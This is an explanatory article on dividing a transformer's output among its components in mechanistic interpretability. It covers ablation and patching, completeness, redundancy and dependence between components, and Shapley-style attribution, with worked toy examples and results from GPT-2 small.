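# Dividing responsibility for a model's output among its components: completeness and double counting

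## Why one component's share of an output is hard to state

Component attribution is a family of methods that divide a neural network's output among its internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behavior by its internal computations. An analyst picks one measured output, such as the model's preference for one word over another, and gives each part an attribution score, a number for how much of the output that part accounts for. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) discuss component attribution alongside feature attribution, which divides an output among pieces of the input, and data attribution, which divides it among training examples.

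A network's components depend on each other and sometimes substitute for each other, so each component's score can look sensible even when the scores add up to far more or far less than the output.

### What a transformer adds up

Most language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the first entry in a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

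Attention heads and MLP blocks add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. It gives the current position and each earlier one a weight, collects information in proportion to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each adds its result independently. An MLP block (also called a feed-forward block) works on each position separately. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector in proportion to its response.

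A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with clearer meanings (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). For attribution, a component is any head, MLP block, neuron or learned feature that an analyst can change separately.

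After the last layer, a final matrix converts the sum into a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total of the exponentials, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the logit difference to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", so they subtracted the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. On a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

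One way of dividing the 3.56 comes free with the architecture. Components only ever add to the stream and the last matrix is linear, so Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, can write each logit as a plain sum:

logit = term from the input token + terms from all heads + terms from all MLP blocks

Most models also rescale the stream just before the last matrix, so the sum is exact only if the analyst treats the scale as fixed. The terms add up correctly, but each covers only what a component adds directly to the final result. In the "Mary" sentences, heads in the last layers copy the name into the output. They attend to "Mary" rather than "John" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer them away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads in the final layers had a large direct effect on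 the logit difference, and that disrupting the signal from the four earlier heads to the copying heads reduced that difference significantly. The sum counts the effect of this steering as part of the copying heads' contribution.

### Circuits and ablation

To track such dependence, researchers draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that is responsible for some behavior. The circuit Wang and colleagues found for the "Mary" sentences has 26 attention heads in seven groups.

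The standard tool for finding and checking circuits is ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value meant to represent its absence. The value can be zero, an average, or the component's activation on a different prompt. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average. They switched to averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep information about the grammar but remove information about which person is which.

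Ablating everything outside a circuit shows what the circuit can do alone. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely this matches the full model's performance. The circuit in "Interpretability in the Wild" reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating one component while everything else runs normally shows how much the output falls without it. This fall is called the component's removal effect, and it is the most obvious candidate for the component's share.

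### Two machines with two parts

The difficulty arises even in a machine with only two parts, A and B, that outputs 1 or 0. An OR machine outputs 1 if at least one part is on, and an AND machine outputs 1 only if both are on. When both parts are on, each machine outputs 1, so there is one unit of output to divide between A and B.

| | OR machine | AND machine |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no part on | 0 | 0 |
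| Output with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with B only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both on | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of A | 0 | 1 |
| Removal effect of B | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of removal effects | 0 | 2 |

In the OR machine, removing A changes nothing because B still produces the output, and vice versa. Both parts score zero, so their total falls short by the whole output. In the AND machine, removing either part destroys the whole output, so each part gets credit for all of it and the output is double counted. The shortfall or surplus is the interaction term, which is what A and B produce together minus the sum of what each produces alone. It is −1 for the OR machine and +1 for the AND machine.

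The OR case is an old puzzle about causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells it with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at the same bottle at the same time. If an effect cannot happen without its cause, neither rock caused the bottle to break, because the other would have broken it anyway. Most people will not accept that, but a search that ablates components one at a time uses the same definition of a cause.

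Real networks rarely switch between just 0 and 1, but a milder version of the problem occurs with continuous values. Suppose either of two neurons alone would drive a later component to 0.9, and both together drive it to 1.0 because it is close to its ceiling. Each neuron's removal effect is then only 0.1, so the two scores sum to 0.2 even though the output is 1.0. An analyst who discards every component scoring below, say, 0.15 would discard both neurons.

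A component's share is easy to state when the components' contributions simply add. If A supplies 0.4 of the output and B supplies 0.6, each regardless of what the other does, then removing A lowers the output by 0.4, removing B lowers it by 0.6, and the two effects sum to the full output. How much attribution scores mislead in practice therefore depends on how much of a model's computation is additive.

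Both kinds of non-additive structure have counterparts in transformers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare a later head that depends on an earlier one to an AND gate, and redundant parallel heads to an OR gate. In GPT-2 small, for instance, backup heads copy the name when an analyst ablates the heads that normally do it. Mueller treats these as a slightly different case from the two rocks, since the backup acts only once the first cause is gone. He knew of no confirmed example in a large language model of the pure case, in which several components are active at once and each would suffice. He also expected most joint causes in networks to be additive, and so detectable by ablating one component at a time.

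Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tried to measure the mix of AND, OR and additive connections in GPT-2 small on the same name task. They sorted each component's incoming connections into these three types, then removed one or two at a time and recorded how far the output distribution moved. Removing two AND connections moved it about as far as removing one. Removing one OR connection moved it little. Removing a second additive connection added substantially to the effect of removing the first.

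This agreement is partly a result of how the connections were sorted. A connection counted as OR only if a search by removal had missed it and a search by restoration had found it, so a single removal should have had a small effect. The test also does not distinguish parts that work simultaneously from a backup that starts up late. In the same experiments, the additive groups contributed considerably more to the output than the AND or OR groups, which fits Mueller's expectation. AND and OR groups seem to account for a minority of what happens in such a model, but removing one component at a time gives a wrong measure of their effects, in a predictable direction.

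### Two properties called completeness

The literature uses the word "completeness" for two different properties, one of scores and one of circuits.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call a set of scores for input features complete if the scores add up to the output on the actual input minus the output on a baseline input, such as a black image. For components, the scores must add up to the full output minus the output in the baseline state. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) uses both names. Sundararajan and colleagues value completeness as a sanity check on how the scores account for the output, especially when the size of the output matters, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

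Many different divisions pass the check. In the OR machine, it rules out scores of 0 and 0 but accepts 1 and 0, 0 and 1, a half each, and even 7 and −6. Serious methods can also pass it and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Their own method, integrated gradients, assigns the whole output of 1 to the first input, because the smaller value limits the result. A Shapley-style average assigns a half to each. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

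Wang and colleagues call a circuit complete if ablating any set of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two with about the same output. They illustrate this with an OR machine built from two identical chains.

The OR machine shows that either property can hold without the other:

- **Complete scores, incomplete circuit.** An analyst gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and reports A alone as the circuit. The scores sum to 1, and A alone does produce the output. But ablating A leaves this one-part circuit at 0 while the full machine, which still has B, stays at 1.
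- **Complete circuit, incomplete scores.** An analyst reports both parts as the circuit and scores them by removal effect. The circuit now matches the machine under every ablation, and the scores sum to 0.

Circuit completeness is also hard to establish, because the number of sets to ablate doubles with every added component. Wang and colleagues sampled sets at random and by functional group, and their 26-head circuit passed on these. They then searched for sets that would make the circuit and model differ more, and found some for which the gap was as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

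Some later work, including that of Chen and colleagues, uses a test that takes less computation, which is to remove the whole circuit from the model and see whether the behavior collapses. This test agrees with the original one on the OR machine, where removing A alone leaves the output intact and so shows that a circuit listing only A is missing B. The tests disagree on the AND machine, where removing A alone brings the output to 0, so a circuit that lists only A passes the later test even though A can do nothing without B. Readers therefore need to know which of these properties a claim of completeness is about.

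### What the scores are for

The methods for computing scores fall into three families. Ablation methods replace or restore a component's activation and measure how much the output changes. Path methods follow the output's changes along a route, either from the baseline to the actual values or through the connections between components, and credit each component with the changes that pass through it. Shapley methods switch the components on one after another and average each component's effect over every possible order. These methods require very different amounts of computation. Removing each head in GPT-2 small once takes 144 ablations, but those heads form about 2 × 10^43 subsets, so Shapley methods have to rely on sampling.

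Someone auditing a model may need the scores to name a cause, choose which component to edit, or predict what a change will do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues organize their survey around the step from locating the responsible components to manipulating them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also covers knowledge editing through localization, and it lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks.

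The same list of scores can serve one of these purposes and fail another. In the AND machine, removal effects of 1 and 1 are wrong as shares because they sum to 2 rather than 1, but they are right for an auditor who wants to stop the behavior, because disabling either part will stop it. In the OR machine, scores of 1 and 0 are complete, but an auditor who relied on them would edit A, and the output would still be 1.

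Some methods estimate the effect of removing a set of components by adding up their scores. One example is COAR, described in the overview by Zhang and colleagues. To show the conflict precisely, the table compares such estimates with the actual effects, using both removal effects and equal shares of the output as scores.

| Change | Actual fall in output | Predicted from removal effects | Predicted from an equal split |
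|---|---|---|---|
| OR machine: remove A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| OR machine: remove A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AND machine: remove A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND machine: remove A and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Removal effects correctly predict what happens when either component is removed alone, but not when both are removed. The equal split predicts the double removal correctly, as any complete set of scores must, but gets the single removals wrong. No other choice of scores predicts all three removals. In the OR machine, A and B would each need a score of 0, but their scores would have to sum to 1. In the AND machine, each would need a score of 1, and the sum would again have to be 1.

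## Setting up the calculation: the parts, their absent state and the measured output

The OR and AND machines came with two parts, an off position for each and an output of 0 or 1. In a language model, the analyst has to choose the parts, their absent states and the output. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) covers methods that score a model's input features by removing them. It defines each method by three choices: how to remove a feature, which model behavior to measure, and how to summarize the effects. Scoring components requires a fourth choice, how to divide the network, because inputs already come divided into words or pixels. Removal effects and Shapley values differ only in how they summarize the effects. Two analysts who use the same method can still disagree because they chose different parts, absent states or outputs.

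### Parts that do not contain one another

Besides heads, MLP blocks, neurons and learned features, an analyst can intervene on the residual stream at one layer and position, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for finding circuits that can score components at two levels of detail. The node level gives one score to each head or MLP block, while the neuron level gives one to each MLP neuron and each channel of a head (one of the numbers the head computes before it writes to the stream). Neuron-level scores take more computation, but they refer to the same units that the toolkit's editing functions change.

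A list that mixes components from different levels can count the same contribution twice. Suppose a head's 64 channels together add 1.2 to the logit difference. A list that contains the head and all its channels totals 2.4, even if the model's computation is perfectly additive. The same double counting occurs when a list includes both a layer's neurons and its learned features, which are two descriptions of the same activity. It also occurs when a list includes both the residual stream at layer 8 and a head in an earlier layer, because the stream already includes what the head wrote.

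Two parts can both be on the list even if one depends on the other, as long as neither contains the other. The heads that copy "Mary" depend on the four heads that steer them, but an analyst can ablate either group and leave the other running.

Merging parts changes the result too. An analyst who treats both halves of the OR machine as one part finds a removal effect of 1, the whole output, and no interaction. Scores for 12 layers may therefore come closer to adding up to the whole output than scores for 144 heads, because each layer's score includes the joint effects within that layer.

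The list does not have to cover the whole model. Everything off the list runs normally in every experiment, and what it produces by itself becomes part of the baseline output. For example, *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) divides a logit among MLP neurons and attention channels, and treats the direct contribution of the token and position embeddings as a baseline outside the sum. The contributions can be positive or negative, and they cancel heavily: across 18 models, those that pushed away from the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net total. One prediction depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute sizes, but on dozens when measured against the net. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the net, so negative scores have to stay negative.

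### The absent state

A component's absent state is the value that replaces its activation in an ablation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the usual replacements and adds a new one.

| Ablation | Replacement value | What the component's score then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | Everything the component writes, including anything it writes on every prompt |
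| Mean | Its average over a set of prompts | Its departure from that average |
| Resample | Its value on a randomly chosen prompt | The difference between this prompt and others like it |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt that differs in one chosen respect | Only the information that differs between the two prompts |
| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones, on average | The least damage that losing prompt-specific information can do |

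Each replacement has known weaknesses. Zero is an arbitrary value, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, and we have no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections to the mean: it can put the model in a state it never normally enters, it can affect performance unpredictably, and it removes variation the model may need. The paper uses means anyway, because a stricter test based on resampling was much harder to satisfy.

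Heimersheim and Nanda prefer matched prompts, which let an analyst ask precise but narrow questions. If the analyst replaces activations on "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with activations on "Joe Biden is the leader of", the scores pick out components that track which leader is named. Components that establish that the answer should be a country do the same thing on both prompts, so they score zero even if the model's output depends on them.

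Li and Janson argue that a replacement can do damage in two ways. It deletes information about the current prompt, which is the effect the analyst wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which they call spoofing, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or receives contradictory signals. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest expected loss, which keeps spoofing as small as a fixed replacement can. Zero, the mean and a random draw all carry no information about the current prompt, so the expected loss from each is an average of the losses from constant values. An average cannot be lower than its lowest member, so the best constant does at most as much damage as any of them.

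On the name task in GPT-2 small, the loss from optal ablation for the median head or MLP block was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of the loss from resampling and 33% of the loss from mean ablation. By Li and Janson's argument, most of the loss measured by the older methods was spoofing. The ranking of the components also changed. Scores from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with scores from matched prompts, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

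If most prompts in the test set have the same answer, optimal ablation can make a component that normally produces that answer look unimportant, because the best constant can supply it instead. The best constant for a component may also depend on which other components are absent. An analyst who chooses a new constant for each set of absent components will mix the effect of removing components with the effect of changing the constants.

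In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin kept only the components that his method had picked out for a prediction and replaced everything else. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The choice of absent state mattered much less when he replaced only the picked components, which changed the prediction in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases. He attributes the 33% survival rate with zeros to the cancellation described above, because zeroing the rest of the model also deletes everything that pushed against the prediction. Restoration effects, which leave all but one part absent, should therefore depend more on the absent state than removal effects do.

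Removal effects still vary with the choice of absent state. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests how well a ranking by single ablations identifies the backup heads in GPT-2 small, using the probability that a random backup head ranks above a random other head. This probability was 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with means, where guessing would give 0.5. However, *Beyond Importance* (2026) finds the same component, the first layer's MLP block, at the top of a factual recall ranking under zeros, means and values from another prompt, although the sizes of the measured effects differed. A change of absent state can therefore alter the components' shares without changing which component ranks first, so an auditor who reports percentages has more reason to repeat the calculation with a second absent state than one who only names the leading component.

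The absent state also determines how much interaction there is to divide. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is at most the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves the rest, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two states. Similar prompts therefore produce small interactions. The correlation between rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by removal and by restoration was 0.92 when the matched prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names.

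Similar prompts, however, can hide a component's contribution. A sentence with swapped names still repeats a name, so the components that detect repetition behave almost the same on both prompts. One head ranks second by removal effect with unrelated names but falls outside the top 26 with swapped names.

### The measured output

Suppose two parts each add 2 to the logit difference between two candidate tokens, and neither affects the other. On the logit scale, each part contributes 2 whether it is added first or last. If the measured output is the probability of the correct token, a part's contribution can change with the order, depending on the logit difference before either part is added.

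| Logit difference with neither part | Probability with neither | With one | With both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.982 | −0.280 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.280 |

In the top row, each part raises the probability by 0.381 when added alone but by only 0.101 when added last. The removal effects therefore sum to 0.202, although the two parts together raise the probability by 0.482. An analyst would conclude that the parts are partly redundant. In the bottom row, the same two parts appear to depend on each other. The curve of the softmax function creates both of these apparent relationships, and neither exists in the network.

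Accuracy is even more misleading. If the logit difference starts at −1, either part alone is enough to make the correct token win, so the pair looks like an OR gate. If it starts at −3, both parts are needed, so the pair looks like an AND gate.

The choice of scale also affects results in practice. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares probability and logit difference on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Both pointed to MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name, but a ratio measuring how strongly the effects favored that token was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

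The distortion is worst when the model is confident. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), removing one of two redundant cues from a text lowers the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favor of an answer) from 4.5 to 2.8, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) argues that much of the interaction researchers find comes from a nonlinear measuring scale like this one rather than from the model's logic.

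For these reasons, researchers usually recommend the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues for it on the grounds that it is unaffected by components that promote both tokens equally and is linear in the residual stream. However, Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise because the wrong token has lost support, which any indiscriminate damage to the model may cause. Using the logit difference also does not make a model additive. In the study with the redundant cues, an additive formula for the log-odds accounted for only about a third of the variation on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

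Probability is the right output to measure when the auditor wants to know how often a model will produce a certain word. The interactions that the softmax introduces are then a real part of what the auditor is measuring, but they are not evidence about how the components work together.

### The value function

Once an analyst has chosen the parts, their absent states and the output to measure, the value function v(S) is the measured output when the parts in S are active and all the others are absent. The amount to divide among the parts is v(all) − v(none).

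The analyst must also define what it means for a component to be active. Suppose the heads that copy "Mary" are active and the heads that steer them are absent. If the copying heads recompute their output from their changed input, they lack the information about which name to copy. If the analyst instead pastes in their saved output from a normal run, they write "Mary" as usual, because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a pasted value already reflects normal versions of all earlier components.

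If an analyst used saved values for all active heads and MLP blocks and fixed replacements for all absent ones, the final stream would be a plain sum, and only the last rescaling step could create interactions in the logit difference. Joint effects in a transformer arise because components recompute their output when earlier ones change. The algebra below works with either saved or recomputed outputs, as long as every v(S) follows the same rule.

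In the OR and AND machines the baseline output was 0. When it is not, the interaction term of two parts needs v(none) added back, because subtracting v(A) and v(B) takes the baseline away twice:

d(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For a set T of any size, the term is an alternating sum over all subsets R of T, including T itself and the empty set:

d(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × v(R)

Here |T| is the number of parts in T. For a single part, d(A) = v(A) − v(none), which is what A adds alone. For the empty set, the term is v(none). Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) uses them to value the stored memories of AI agents, and describes each one as what the members of a set create jointly and no smaller subset creates.

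The terms always add up to the output:

v(S) = sum of d(T) over all subsets T of S

To see why, replace each d(T) by its definition and count how often a particular v(R) appears. It appears once for every T that contains R and lies within S, with a plus or minus sign. If S has at least one part that R lacks, these sets form pairs that differ only in whether they include that part. The two members of each pair have opposite signs, so v(R) cancels. Only v(S) itself has no partner, and it appears once with a plus sign. Applying this to the full set and moving v(none) to the other side gives the total that any complete list of scores must match:

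v(all) − v(none) = sum of d(T) over all non-empty sets T

Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the heads of GPT-2 small into two parts, the 26 heads of the name circuit and the other 118. Compared with a normal run, the logit difference fell by 1.44 without the other heads, by 4.75 without the circuit and by 3.68 without either. Starting from no active heads, the circuit alone therefore adds 2.24, the other heads alone subtract 1.07, and the joint term adds 2.52, which together equal 3.68 within rounding. The other heads lower the logit difference when the circuit is absent and raise it when the circuit is present.

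They report the joint term as −2.52 because they start from the full model and measure what ablations remove. In their convention, redundancy is positive and mutual dependence is negative. With more than two parts, their term for a pair also includes every joint effect that involves the pair and other parts.

The sign of a term is easy to interpret only for pairs. In an OR machine with three parts, each part alone contributes +1, each of the three pairs −1, and the trio +1, for a total of 1. The trio's term is positive, even though all three parts are redundant, because it corrects for the pair terms having subtracted too much.

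An analysis that stops at pairs can also miss an effect completely. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use a machine that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. If absent inputs take random values, knowing one or two inputs does not help predict the output. All single and pair terms are then zero, and the whole effect is in the term for the trio. These terms also depend on the absent state. If absent inputs are 0 and the actual inputs are all 1, the same machine has single terms of +1, pair terms of −2 and a trio term of +4.

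### How often each method counts a joint effect

Suppose the parts in S are active and the analyst switches on one more part, A. The output changes by v(S with A) − v(S). Both values are sums of interaction terms, and every term without A appears in both and cancels. What remains is d(T) for each set T that contains A and whose other members are already active, an identity that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives for input features. The three kinds of scores follow from it:

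- **Restoration effect.** No other part is active, so A receives only d(A). No score includes any joint term.
- **Removal effect.** All other parts are active, so A receives the full d(T) for every set it belongs to. A pair's joint term appears in two scores, and a trio's in three.
- **Shapley value.** The parts switch on one after another, and A receives d(T) only if it is the last member of T to switch on. Over all possible orders, each member of T is last equally often, so each receives an equal share of d(T).

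| | Times it counts a joint term of k parts | OR machine, A and B | AND machine, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoration effects | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Removal effects | k | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Restoration effects therefore add up to the total minus all the joint terms. Removal effects add up to the total plus k − 1 times each joint term, so they fall short of it when the joint terms are negative. Shapley values always add up to the total. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) presents the equal split as a proof that the Shapley value is fair, but the algebra doesn't show whether two components that need each other deserve equal credit.

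Measuring the terms directly soon takes a lot of computation. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the single and pair terms alone require evaluating 10,441 sets of heads. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, warn that an analyst who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. They suggest a check that takes less computation: ablate a group of components together and compare the effect with the sum of the individual removal effects. A difference proves that the components interact, but finding no difference does not rule out interactions, because they may cancel.

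### A five-part example

A small invented model makes it possible to compare methods when the right answer for every set is known. It has five parts, A to E, and each has a switch, a to e, that is 0 when the part is absent and 1 when it is present:

output = 5 × min(1, 0.9a + 0.6b) + 3 × c × d + 2 × e

The switch d is unrelated to the interaction term d(T), which always has a set in brackets. A and B behave like two partly redundant heads that feed a component with a ceiling. C and D produce 3 units together and nothing separately, like a head that depends on an earlier one. E's effect doesn't depend on the others. The formula also gives outputs for switches between 0 and 1, which path methods need.

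With every part absent the output is 0, and with every part present it is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The interaction terms are:

| Set | Calculation | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 0.9 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 × 0.6 | 3 |
| E | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 − 4.5 − 3 | −2.5 |
| C and D | 3 − 0 − 0 | +3 |
| All other sets | | 0 |
| Total | | 10 |

All other sets have a term of zero. The formula is a sum of three pieces that share no parts, so a set that mixes parts from different pieces adds nothing beyond what its smaller subsets contribute.

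The terms depend on how the analyst defines the parts and their absent state. If the analyst merges A and B into one part, that part has a term of 5 and the terms no longer show the redundancy. If the absent state of A is half its normal activity, as it could be under mean ablation, A's own term falls from 4.5 to 2.25 while B's falls only from 3 to 2.75, so B's term becomes larger than A's.

The two joint terms have opposite signs and nearly cancel, so judging the scores by their total can miss both interactions. Restoration effects sum to 9.5 and removal effects to 10.5, so the check by MacLeod and colleagues is only 5% off when applied to all five parts at once. Applying it to A and B, and then to C and D, would reveal the interactions.

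## Removing or restoring one component at a time

The simplest attribution scores come from two experiments. In the first, an analyst removes one component from a working model and records how far the output falls. In the second, the analyst disables the behavior, restores one component and records how far the output rises. The two experiments rank the parts of the five-part example in very different orders.

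### The two procedures

Heimersheim and Nanda describe both experiments with a pair of prompts. The model shows the behavior on the clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but not on the corrupted prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". The measured output could be the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". To find a component's removal effect, the analyst:

1. runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the component's activation;
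2. runs the model on the clean prompt and records the output;
3. runs the clean prompt again, pastes the saved activation over the component's own, and lets all later components recompute;
4. subtracts the new output from the recorded one.

To measure the restoration effect, the analyst saves the component's activation from a run on the clean prompt, pastes it into a run on the corrupted prompt, and records how much the output rises. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. They call the reverse experiment, which pastes an activation from the corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt, noising.

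A large removal effect means the behavior depends on the component when the rest of the model works normally. A large restoration effect means restoring the component is enough to bring the behavior back when the model is otherwise run on a corrupted prompt. Neither result implies the other. In an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompts are random words, removing the head, the neuron or either word's embedding destroys the answer, but only the neuron brings it back when restored alone. Restoring the head fails because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron works because its saved activation comes from a run that contained both words.

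Analysts often claim more than a removal or restoration experiment supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes studies that report a set of components as the mechanism because patching it changed the behavior. Patching shows that the set can shift the output, but other sets may be able to do so too. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealized model in which several carriers hold the same information. If each carrier is strong enough to flip the model's decision, pasting in any one flips it, even though removing any one may change nothing. The effects of pasting and removing depend on different quantities, and neither limits the other.

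### Scores for the five-part example

In the five-part example, A and B are partly redundant, C and D work only together, and E acts independently. The full output is 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 10.5 |
| Restoration effect | 4.5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Removal minus restoration | −2.5 | −2.5 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

Without A, B still supplies 3 of the 5 units that the pair produces, so removing A lowers the output by only 2. When A alone is restored, it supplies 4.5. An auditor who uses removal effects would put C and D at the top and might drop B. Using restoration effects, the same auditor would put A and B at the top and drop C and D.

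The sums come close to the correct total only because large errors cancel. Removal effects assign A and B a total of 2.5 units when they produce 5, and assign C and D a total of 6 when they produce 3. Restoration effects assign 7.5 to A and B and nothing to C and D. If C and D produced 2.5 units together instead of 3, the full output would be 9.5 and both sums would match it exactly, but the scores for the four components would be just as misleading.

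Averaging the two scores gives 3.25, 1.75, 1.5, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 10. This works because the example has no joint terms larger than pairs. The average counts each pair's term once, but it would count a trio's term one and a half times.

### A component and its bypass

The bottom row of the table has an exact counterpart in real networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues divide the model into a component M and its bypass, which is everything that carries information around M, such as the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Later components recompute from whatever M and the bypass send them. Four runs cover every combination of clean and corrupted values:

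- v(none): both M and the bypass are corrupted.
- v(M): only M is clean.
- v(bypass): only the bypass is clean.
- v(both): both are clean.

The two scores and the interaction are then:

restoration effect = v(M) − v(none)

removal effect = v(both) − v(bypass)

interaction = v(both) − v(M) − v(bypass) + v(none)

Adding the first and third lines gives the second, so the removal effect equals the restoration effect plus the interaction. The total effect of changing the prompt also divides exactly:

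v(both) − v(none) = restoration effect of M + restoration effect of the bypass + interaction

In causal mediation analysis, the statistical theory behind these experiments, the removal effect is the natural indirect effect and the restoration effect is the pure indirect effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers have treated the removal effect as the component's own contribution, although it includes all of the component's interaction with the bypass.

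The division is complete for each component, but every component has a different bypass, so scores taken from different divisions need not add up to the total. Suppose one component writes a signal worth 1 unit and a second component only passes it on. Removing either one loses the whole unit, and restoring either one brings it back. The scores therefore sum to 2 in both experiments, even though the interaction with the bypass is zero for both components.

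Restoration can double count a signal that passes through several components on the list. In the standard procedure, a restored activation already contains the effects of earlier components, and later components recompute and can pass the restored signal on. In the algebra of the value function, restoration effects never include a joint term, because all other components are held at their absent values during a restoration.

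### Removing several components together

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove that the joint effect of removing a set of components equals the sum of the individual removal effects plus a cross term for every pair and larger group in the set. A pair's cross term is positive if the two components overlap and negative if they depend on each other. This is the opposite of the sign convention used here for interaction terms. In the relay example, the cross term is −1 because the joint effect is 1 unit and the individual effects sum to 2.

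They measured cross terms in GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should prefer endings above 41. Removing MLP 1 (the second MLP block, since numbering starts at 0) lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, giving a cross term of 0.216, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones. An earlier analysis of this circuit had described MLPs 0 to 3 mostly as a chain in which each block relies on those before it. A pure chain would give only negative cross terms, like those between MLP 0 and each of the other three. The positive cross term shows that MLP 1 and MLP 2 partly do the same job, so removing them one at a time understates how much they matter together.

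An auditor who plans to change two components needs to measure the effect of changing them together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) considers a head X whose replacement moves the logit difference by 0.5. Patching X alone generally cannot show whether the effect will still be 0.5 after a change elsewhere in the circuit, so the paper recommends running the interventions that the usual experiment omits. If the other change is to head Y, the effect of X after that change is the difference between the output with only Y changed and the output with both changed.

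### Disagreement across tasks and models

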